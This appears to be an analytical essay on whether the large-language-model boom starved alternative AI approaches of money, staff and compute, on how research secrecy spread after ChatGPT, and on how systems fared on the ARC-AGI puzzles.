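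World Labs is a less clear case, because it may not be much of an attempt at AGI. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, co-founded it in 2024. The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs* reports that the company raised $230 million within four months and $1.23 billion by February 2026. In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares. World Labs says it is working towards "spatial intelligence", and Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* explains that its models build or simulate three-dimensional scenes. Such models are useful for training robots, but LeCun wants world models for planning.

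Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, the month of Chollet's interview, and has raised $3 billion. He told Patel that the company was concentrating on research and might build superintelligence without first selling weaker systems. He implied that it was trying something different from its rivals but did not say what, so outsiders can't tell how far its approach departs from LLMs.

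Investors have also backed less famous founders. Odyssey, another world-model company, raised $310 million at a $1.45 billion valuation in June (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*).

All this is small compared with spending on LLMs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, everything that AMI Labs, Ineffable and World Labs had raised would have covered about a month of Anthropic's computing.

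Although the gain was smaller, the alternatives did gain money. AMI Labs raised about 40 times as much in one round as DeepMind raised in 2013 ($25 million). Etzioni thinks investors are paying these prices because they hope to find "the second coming of OpenAI". If he is right, world models and reinforcement learning received this money because LLMs had succeeded, as the growth reply implies.

Chollet's own approach, program synthesis, has attracted less interest. Etzioni doesn't list it among the ideas these companies are selling, which include world models, reinforcement learning, new chips and formal mathematical reasoning. He found that nearly all the founders came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford, and concluded that investors were "pricing CVs, not products". A researcher with a good idea but no famous employer would probably have had much more trouble raising money.

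### Researchers and their teams

The best evidence that alternatives to LLMs lost resources outright comes from OpenAI. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the LLMs behind ChatGPT (*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, republished by The Irish Times, 2026). OpenAI's researchers have to ask senior managers for computing time. Several people said that researchers not working on LLMs often got none, or too little to test their ideas. One said that OpenAI had closed other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

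Jerry Tworek had led OpenAI's work on reasoning and wanted to study continual learning, which Hassabis thinks AGI may still need. People close to Tworek said managers refused him more staff and computing power, and he left in January 2026. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly found OpenAI's existing LLM design more promising than Tworek's approach. Pachocki may have been right about that approach, but this is the kind of case Chollet was worried about, in which a senior researcher with a strong record could not get the resources to try a different approach.

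OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account. He said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had proposed themselves. Both accounts could be true, because long-term research on LLMs would count towards Chen's total. Neither side gave a figure for work outside LLMs.

Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined DeepMind to do research "suddenly" had to build products for Google. Nolan also cites a Financial Times report from July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper within a year. Some moved to Gemini, Google's LLM, but others moved to enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion.

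More such changes may follow. Google reorganised DeepMind in August 2026, after Gemini fell behind its rivals. An engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said Google usually responds to failure with a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A Google spokesperson said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

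The most detailed figures on departures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, so at least 60 per cent joined companies competing to build LLMs. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic in June, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. They may have left other work to do so. Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI probably didn't take him away from an alternative, since he was already working on LLMs as one of the leaders of Gemini.

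Zeki also reports that DeepMind's staff shifted away from LLMs and related models and towards robotics and scientific uses of machine learning. Specialists in LLMs and related models made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left and 15.6 per cent of those who joined. This is weak evidence against the diversion claim, because DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left. At that rate, it would have lost 19 of these specialists and hired 31 for every 100 departures. It therefore probably ended the year with more of them, and could expand in robotics without taking anyone away from LLMs.

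Meta has moved more sharply towards LLMs. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun founded, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026) contrasts LeCun's new company with Meta's growing effort on LLMs. FAIR lost its best-known advocate of world models, but his company is devoted to them and has raised about a billion dollars.

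The competition for staff also wastes some of the boom's money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that frequent departures interrupt projects and leave companies paying repeatedly to recruit from the same small group. Higher pay eventually attracts new people to AI, but meanwhile universities and small companies working on other approaches have to compete with those salaries.

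### Who gets the computers

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute only 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion to the training runs that produced released models. They also found low shares at two smaller Chinese companies, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax.

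The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and basic research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much went to ideas other than LLMs. Even 5 per cent of this remaining spending would have been $225 million, about as much as World Labs raised in its first four months. A large laboratory can therefore be a major funder of alternatives while giving them a very small share of its budget, and a small change in its priorities can badly harm them. The OpenAI figures are rough because they depend partly on projections the company showed to investors.

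Sutskever told Patel that $3 billion goes further at Safe Superintelligence than at a larger company, which also has to pay for serving customers and for engineers and sales staff to support its products. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that OpenAI had to divide that money among many more projects. Epoch AI's figures support Patel's point, since running models for users took only about a quarter of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. But Sutskever may need only enough computing power to show that one new idea works.

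Universities have far less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI gives about $2 an hour as a typical price for renting an H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. At that price, a university group with $100,000 a year to spend could keep nearly six of these chips running. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

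Sutskever estimated that six modern chips are more than enough to repeat any experiment in the original transformer paper. But Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after people tested it on larger and larger computers, and Sutskever agreed. So a university can still invent a new method, but it will probably need a company's help to show that the method works on a large scale. Ted Senator (2026) says in *Implications for AI Research* that the cost of large models has helped to draw researchers from universities into industry.

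Epoch AI estimates that the five leading LLM developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was already being used to select posts and advertisements for social media users or to run other companies' models, so it was not free for research on alternatives such as program synthesis.

The boom has also made chips much more plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. Rental prices still rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic most likely caused this. At the higher price, the university group's $100,000 would rent between four and five chips instead of nearly six. Researchers on fixed budgets lose computing power when prices rise, whatever approach they favour.

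### How long the shortage lasted

World Labs and Safe Superintelligence had both raised large sums by September 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AMI Labs did not do so until March 2026, 40 months after ChatGPT's release.

During those 40 months, LeCun was working on world models at Meta and Silver was working on reinforcement learning at DeepMind. An approach that advanced at half its normal speed for 40 months would end up 20 months behind. If new funding then raised it to twice its normal speed, it would catch up in another 20 months, plus the time needed to hire people and find computers.

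Even this may exaggerate the loss. Before the boom, investors were not offering a billion dollars to new companies working on world models. LeCun may have waited 40 months for money that he would never have received without the boom. The argument for a real loss is stronger where an approach had resources and then lost them, as some of OpenAI's projects apparently did.

Tworek left OpenAI because he could not do the research he wanted, and Silver and LeCun left large companies to pursue their own ideas. Pressure to work on LLMs can push researchers into start-ups, where investors may give them more than their old employers would. This helps only researchers whom investors already want to fund. Program synthesis, Chollet's own approach, has had no publicly known funding round comparable with AMI's, so its shortage may not have ended.

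### If the boom ends badly

LLMs attracted money to AI, but that money could leave if they disappoint investors. Senator looks back to the 1980s, when companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Investment reached about $1 billion in 1985. But the programs were expensive to maintain, could not learn, and became unreliable when a case fell outside their rules. Disappointed customers and investors withdrew, and funding for AI research fell as well.

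The present boom is far larger. Senator cites Stanford's estimate that corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. He also counted papers with LLMs in the title at the main conference of the AAAI, the association behind the 2025 survey on scaling. He found one in 2022 and 264 in 2025. The conference's first meeting, in 1980, had only eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in the title.

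He thinks the boom could end in disillusionment, as the expert-systems boom did, or in a gradual return to realistic expectations. It could also turn out to have been justified. He hopes for the gradual return, with LLMs becoming one tool among many, and thinks this is the most likely outcome.

The bust of the 1980s led funders to move from more general work on AI to specific applications such as language and image processing. But the failures also gave researchers a reason to study machine learning, because a system that could learn its own rules would not need experts to write them. A bust could therefore reduce total research and still help an idea that the boom had overshadowed.

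One possible reply is that investors can tell the approaches apart. AMI Labs raised its money by arguing that LLMs were not enough, so LeCun would have a better case for his alternative if LLMs disappointed people. Etzioni's evidence makes this less reassuring, because if investors chose these companies for their founders' careers, many may not understand the research well enough to know which to keep supporting.

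Some investors may also have less to invest if AI crashes. Nvidia has put money into nine of the twelve laboratories on Etzioni's list, and it earns much of its income by selling chips for LLMs. AMD is paying for World Labs with its own shares, which would probably lose value in a crash.

Etzioni observes that biotechnology investors usually release money in stages, as a company produces results, whereas the new laboratories received theirs in large rounds. He considers the large rounds a mistake, but they could help research survive a downturn. If AMI Labs spent $200 million a year, its first round would last about five years. A university group that depends on annual grants has no such reserve.

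Computing power might be easier to get after a crash. Senator recalls that the specialised machines built for expert systems lost out to cheaper general-purpose ones. If demand for LLMs fell, the chips they run on would probably become cheaper to rent, and researchers who still had salaries could then afford larger experiments.

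## How far frontier research closed, and what secrecy costs

Cheaper chips help a researcher less if she uses them to repeat experiments that a company has already run in secret. Chollet blamed OpenAI for this secrecy, and the leading companies now disclose much less about their models. But most other researchers publish more code and data than they used to, and rivals matched OpenAI's most important secret of 2024 in only about four months.

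### What the leading companies withhold

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, it published enough detail for another rich company to attempt a copy. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld almost all such detail, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion adjustable values | Withheld |
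| Design | Number and width of layers, with other settings | A transformer, with no further details |
| Training data | Five sources and the share of each | Public and licensed data, with no further details |
| Computing power | About 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations | Withheld |
| Training | Learning rate, batch size and length | Text prediction, then human feedback, with no settings |

Even in 2020, OpenAI shared knowledge about GPT-3 but never released its weights. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI showed that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. Rivals could conclude from this that a huge training run was a fairly safe investment, but they didn't learn how to carry one out. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for secrecy at the time and that safety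 would become more important later.

Google also began to disclose less about its models. In 2022 it reported that PaLM, its largest language model, had 540 billion adjustable values and was trained on 780 billion word fragments. Its report on PaLM 2 in May 2023 left out the model's size and the details of its design. The first Gemini report, that December, gave sizes only for the two smallest versions, which run on phones.

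In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former DeepMind researchers, that the lab had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic could face a six-month embargo. The researchers also said DeepMind was reluctant to release work that made Gemini look worse than its competitors, which resembles Chollet's complaint about unpublished failures. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today.

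By then such secrecy was normal. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counted 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without training code and only four with fully open training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their most expensive models. The largest reported models have stayed near a trillion adjustable values for three years, probably because the companies with the largest models have stopped reporting their size.

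Another measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, fell sharply in 2025 but is harder to interpret. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 for what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

Changes in method explain some of the rise and fall in scores. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. In 2025 the researchers revised their criteria and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half.

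Wan and colleagues also listed six companies whose own scores fell, by a total of 93 points. Meta and the French company Mistral, which had both become known for releasing open weights, lost 66 of those points, and OpenAI lost 14. The new criteria make these comparisons inexact too, but some of the changes are easy to verify. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google was late in releasing its documents on Gemini 2.5.

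A company can score badly on the index and still help other researchers a great deal, because the index also covers topics like energy use and rules for customers, which have little to do with scientific progress. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points, although DeepSeek had just published one of the most useful papers of the year.

### What other researchers share

Outside the frontier companies, AI research has become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used an LLM to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among papers that reported experiments, the share that both provided code and used open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. The conferences also grew tenfold, so the number of papers doing both rose from about 120 to more than 7,000.

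They estimated that other researchers could reproduce 64 per cent of the 2024 papers, up from 28 per cent in 2014. That estimate is much less certain, because it relies on an earlier attempt to reproduce 22 papers, which succeeded for six of the seven with both code and data and five of the 15 with data alone. The LLM also checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to its code, and that code may be incomplete or broken.

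The share of papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. Coakley and colleagues found that from 2018, company papers were better documented than academic ones. They suggest that companies may now publish mainly what no longer gives them an advantage.

If so, secrecy can make the remaining papers look more open. Suppose companies publish 100 papers, 40 of them with code. If they then withhold 50 of the 60 without code, the share with code rises from 40 to 80 per cent, though they have shared nothing new. This can't explain most of the increase across the five conferences, since academics write most of the papers, but it could explain why company papers improved faster.

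Companies also write fewer of the most influential papers on their own. Stanford HAI looked at the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year and attributed 19 to industry in 2022 and six in 2024. These counts exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024 and Microsoft to five, so companies still take part in influential research.

Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* describes a July 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, by Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis. They examined 317 AI companies worth more than $1 billion and found that 166 had never led a published paper. Many of the 166 may build products on other companies' models and have little research to hide. The figure shows that a company can become very valuable without publishing, but not that companies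 which used to publish have stopped.

OpenAI's papers received 39.4 per cent of citations to papers from the 317 companies. Papers collect citations over many years, so much of that total probably comes from work OpenAI published before it became secretive. Only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers, and the company now employs about 4,500 people.

OpenAI was never a large publisher. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compared 23 companies and found that OpenAI had the fewest works, at 163. The bibliographic database linked only 81 of these to the company, and the researchers found the other 82 on its website. The 163 works had about 20,000 citations, an average of more than 120 each. When OpenAI closed its research, the field lost a small number of papers that many people would have used.

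### Whether OpenAI caused the closure

Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* supports part of Chollet's accusation. For a decade, big technology companies had recruited academics by promising they could still publish. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, top AI companies asked employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, announced in February 2023 that Google would now publish its work only after turning it into products. Dean told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

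He made this announcement a month before OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, so Google was reacting to ChatGPT's success rather than copying OpenAI's decision to withhold details of GPT-4. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4 and didn't disclose the model's size either. OpenAI seems to have changed the field's habits mainly by showing how much money a language model could make.

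Some companies may have begun to withdraw from conferences before ChatGPT's release. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten conferences for company funding. The share with such funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. ChatGPT can't have caused that fall, because researchers submitted the 2022 papers before its release.

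The fall is small, and Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may have been publishing through their own websites. Google and DeepMind still published important work on LLMs in 2022. DeepMind, for instance, showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used, which helped everyone who trained LLMs. So 2023 still looks like the year frontier research closed.

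OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an earlier language model, for almost nine months because it feared misuse. But even without these concerns, it would have had a commercial reason to keep GPT-4's design secret.

Investors gave companies little reason to publish. Herald Business reports that Loisel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.017, effectively zero, between a company's valuation and its number of papers. Publishing may help a company recruit researchers, but it doesn't appear to raise its valuation.

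Without OpenAI, the same pressures would probably have arrived a little later. Google already had a capable chatbot that it had not released. Anthropic has said that it finished training a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose to wait. But former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so it might not have existed without OpenAI. A reasonable guess is that another company would have had a popular chatbot within a year or two, and its rivals would have begun protecting their methods then. On that guess, OpenAI would be responsible for one or two years of secrecy, and competition would be responsible for the rest.

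Competition can push a company that is behind towards openness, because it has less to hide and can attract users and researchers by giving its work away. For example, Meta released its Llama models, and DeepSeek published a method that OpenAI had kept secret.

### How quickly rivals found out

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and it published graphs showing that scores improved with more training and more time to reason. It did not describe the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

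DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. The model did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek released the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

In the central step, the model writes several answers to a problem with a known solution, and a program checks which are right. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average for that problem.

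Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. DeepSeek's formula subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Because the formula compares the answers with one another, DeepSeek did not need to train a second large model to estimate how well the first should have done.

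DeepSeek also reported two approaches that had not worked well for it: rewarding individual steps of an argument, and searching through possible steps the way AlphaGo searches through moves. Another team could now avoid repeating these attempts, or investigate why they had failed.

Other researchers used the paper almost immediately. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues had reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that played a number game. Hugging Face began an open reconstruction of the whole training process. By March, a team in Singapore had found that DeepSeek's formula unintentionally encouraged long wrong answers and had published a correction. Outsiders could not make such improvements to o1 because OpenAI had kept its methods secret.

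Other developers were also close to the answer DeepSeek found. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a similar method the same week. The Allen Institute for AI had described training with automatically checked answers in November 2024. Chen, OpenAI's research chief, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the central ideas behind o1.

OpenAI had nevertheless helped its rivals by announcing that the general approach worked. It told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it had not done this deliberately, but that web pages in its training data might have contained some of that output. If the output did help DeepSeek, rivals can learn from a closed model even when its developer publishes nothing.

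The 130-day gap also leaves out the time before o1's release. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, and in July 2024 that the project, by then called Strawberry, was about reasoning. If Q* led to o1, outsiders waited at least 14 months between OpenAI's early success and DeepSeek's paper.

Researchers outside Google, however, could work on long inputs, which Knoop had given as an example of a secret, without waiting for Google to explain its method. In February 2024 Google announced that Gemini 1.5 could take in a million word fragments at once, but it did not explain how. The same week, Hao Liu and colleagues at Berkeley released an open model that could take in as many, using a technique that Liu had helped to publish the previous October. Their model was much weaker, and nobody outside Google knows whether the two methods are alike.

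Epoch AI has estimated how long models with open weights take to match the best closed ones. It put the lag at about a year in November 2024 but only about four months in 2026. The lag measures how long a lead in performance lasts, not how long a method stays secret. A developer may catch up by a different method, and may release the weights while disclosing little about the training data. Some of the closed companies' secrets may last much longer than four months, or never come out.

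Even a short period of secrecy wastes effort. Suppose four companies each assign 50 researchers to rediscover a rival's method, and they take four months. If a published paper would have let them do it in one month, secrecy has added 600 person-months, or 50 person-years, of work. Some of that work would still be useful, since people who rediscover a method sometimes find a better one, but the researchers could have spent the rest of the time on something new.

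### What secrecy cost other sciences

Economists have studied cases in other sciences where some knowledge became harder to get while similar knowledge remained available.

The human genome is one of the clearest examples of restricted access to research data. The company Celera sequenced some genes before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. It charged companies for access to the data and restricted how people could share it. Once the public project sequenced a gene, anyone could use the data freely. The project had covered all of Celera's genes by the end of 2003, so the restrictions lasted about two years at most.

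In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared these genes with others and followed individual genes as they became public. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. The effect persisted after the restrictions ended, perhaps because researchers who had started on other genes did not switch back. If AI researchers behave similarly, a secret kept for four months could affect what they work on for years.

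The 20 to 30 per cent figure applies to work on the restricted genes, though, not to genetics as a whole. Suppose scientists would have done 100 studies on each of two genes, but restrictions on one lead them to move ten of its studies to the other. The restricted gene would have 90 studies and the open one 110, a measured gap of 18 per cent, although the total hasn't changed. Similarly, an AI researcher who can't study GPT-4 may study Llama instead and learn much the same thing.

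Celera's involvement also had a benefit, since the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race. Investors might likewise have put less money into language models if companies had been required to publish their methods. A full estimate of the harm from secrecy would have to subtract the benefits of work that people did only because they could keep it secret.

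Ownership alone appears to do less harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. An inventor has to describe an invention publicly to get a patent, whereas Celera restricted access to the information itself. AI companies that withhold their training methods are closer to Celera.

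A change in American patent law offers evidence about shorter publication delays. From late 2000, the patent office published most applications 18 months after filing, about two years earlier than it otherwise would have. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), by Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu, reported that knowledge then spread faster and nearly identical patents became less common. People had apparently been duplicating work they couldn't see. DeepMind's six-month embargo is much shorter than two years, but AI research also moves much faster than most inventing. However, a patent still protects an inventor after publication, while an AI company that reveals an unpatented training method loses most of its advantage.

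The First World War largely cut scientists on each side off from the other side's work, including the best of it, and the Allies continued to boycott German and Austrian scientists until the mid-1920s. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, examined the consequences by comparing scientists whose fields had depended on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had depended on leading research from their own country.

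Scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. This difference is the best support for Chollet's concern, because the leading AI companies have withheld their most advanced work while the number of open papers has grown.

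But the separation in Europe was far more severe. It lasted for years, affected whole fields at once, and kept scientists from meeting. In AI, researchers who leave OpenAI for Anthropic take what they know with them, and anyone can pay to use the models and study their behavior. Academics with no frontier laboratory nearby are most like a French chemist without German journals, because they hear less of the informal talk about research.

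During the Second World War the American government ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 patent applications secret, many of them on radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It cancelled nearly all the orders when the war ended. Daniel Gross found in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) that companies moved their inventing away from the affected areas, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made it harder for later inventors to build on the hidden work.

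Only some of this applies to AI. The orders kept inventors from getting patents and made their inventions harder to sell, so companies had good reason to work on something else. But OpenAI can sell access to a model while hiding how it works, which makes that area of research more attractive to its rivals. The orders also made it harder for later inventors to build on hidden work, and this applies better to AI, especially to academics who want to improve a method they can't see.

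A study of laboratory mice is relevant to Chollet's wish for more variety. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to some genetically engineered mice and set conditions for scientists who used them. The US National Institutes of Health negotiated easier access for academics in 1998 and 1999. *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by Fiona Murray and colleagues, compares research on these mice with research on other engineered mice. Easier access led to more research, and much of the increase came from scientists taking new directions.

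Zollman's simulations suggested that sharing can reduce variety, but the simulated researchers were sharing results that made one method look better than another. The mice were tools that people with different ideas could use for different purposes, and open weights are too. The ARC Prize ran its contest without internet access, so entrants couldn't use a closed model such as GPT-4. The winners in 2024 started from an open model that Nvidia had adapted from one of Mistral's.

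## Whether reasoning and hybrid systems needed language models

The winners of the 2024 ARC Prize built their entry on an open language model, although Chollet's puzzles contain no words and he had designed them to be hard for LLMs. Defenders of LLMs can cite this as evidence that better systems had to be built on language models. The puzzles are a good test of that claim because some teams have tried to solve them with language models and others without, and a few have measured what each part of their system contributed.

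The ARC-AGI benchmark now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, require the solver to infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Scores on hidden puzzles are more trustworthy than scores on public ones, which developers can study in advance.

### Program search in 2020

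The best program in the first contest solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles without a neural network, while GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same spring, scored zero. The program's author worked through public puzzles by hand and turned the recurring steps into more than a hundred small operations on grids. The program tried short sequences of these operations on each new puzzle.

Other entrants' programs solved different puzzles, and the organisers later counted that the entries together had solved 49 per cent of the hidden set, although no single program solved that many. Program search could therefore solve these puzzles when language models could solve none. The organisers saw the 49 per cent as a weakness of the test, since it meant that brute force was enough for many puzzles. The programs also depended on people who knew which operations were worth trying.

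### Adding a language model

Jack Cole's entry had reached about 35 per cent by June 2024, almost entirely thanks to test-time training. It used a language model with 240 million parameters, roughly 700 times fewer than GPT-3. Chollet told Patel that Cole had also trained the model beforehand on millions of computer-generated puzzles. It is hard to say how much the language training contributed, because the generated puzzles taught the model much more directly what to expect. Chollet was unimpressed by that preparation, saying that a five-year-old who had never seen such a puzzle could solve more than half of them.

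*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that test-time training also produced the top scores in the next two contests. The 2025 winners, a team named NVARC, scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. They too used artificial puzzles heavily.

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, a June 2024 blog post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt's software ran every program on the worked examples and discarded those that gave wrong answers. GPT-4o also tried to repair some of the more promising failed programs. The system solved about half of the public puzzles he tested, whereas GPT-4o solved about 9 per cent of the public set when it answered directly.

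GPT-4o proposed plausible programs and the search rejected bad guesses, a combination close to the hybrid Chollet wanted. Blind search would have made almost no progress in 8,000 attempts, because ordinary Python allows far more programs than even a large vocabulary of grid operations.

The network in such a hybrid does not have to learn from human text. Kevin Ellis and colleagues had already published one such system, DreamCoder, in 2021. It learned to write small programs by solving problems, and it added useful pieces of its solutions to its own vocabulary. But DreamCoder started from a simple hand-made programming language and handled only short programs, whereas the GPT-4o model Greenblatt used had been trained on an enormous amount of code.

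Later hybrids also automated some of the work that people had done in 2020. Chollet and Knoop's report lists SOAR as the winner of the second prize for papers. SOAR trains an LLM on its own attempts so that it gets better at writing and repairing programs. It needs neither a hand-made vocabulary of operations nor a collection of solved puzzles.

### Reasoning models

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested an early version of o3, OpenAI's successor to its reasoning model o1. It solved 75.7 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when OpenAI used 172 times as much computing power. Six months earlier, Chollet had told Patel he was sceptical that an LLM would reach 80 per cent within a year, but that if one did, people would have to look at how it had done so.

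OpenAI had trained the early version of o3 on some of the public puzzles, which the rules allowed. The version it released in April 2025 scored much lower, at 53 per cent on its medium setting. Even so, size alone could not explain the improvement, because GPT-4.5, which was far larger than its predecessors but lacked the training in reasoning, reached only about 10 per cent, The Decoder reported. The language model could put a possible rule into words and apply it, and reinforcement learning taught it to keep working on a problem and give up ideas that failed.

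On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored only 1 or 2 per cent. Further gains came from both better models and the software around them. The company Poetiq built a loop in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly proposed and corrected its solutions. Chollet and colleagues verified that this raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a 2026 issue of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that GPT-5.6 scored above 90 per cent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

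Some of this success may come from familiarity with the test. In one solution, a version of Gemini 3 used ARC's colour names for the numbers in a grid, although nobody had mentioned ARC or colours to it. Chollet and colleagues concluded that its training data must have included a lot of ARC material, but they could not measure how much this had helped.

Chollet's group made the broader claim that today's reasoning systems work well only in areas that their initial training covered, and that a loop like Poetiq's cannot make up for missing knowledge. The group regards this as a defect, because people can reason about things they know little about. But the claim also partly supports the defenders of LLMs. If it is right, today's reasoning models do need something like a language model's knowledge, though a different kind of system might not.

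### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Systems are scored against a capable human beginner. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the organisers divide the person's number of moves by the system's and square the result. If a person finishes a level in 10 moves and a system takes 20, the system gets 25 per cent. It gets no extra credit for using fewer moves than the person.

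Every frontier model scored below 1 percent at the launch in March 2026. General knowledge sometimes hindered the models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a case in which GPT-5.5 tentatively identified an unfamiliar game as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result. Using software written by hand for one known game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

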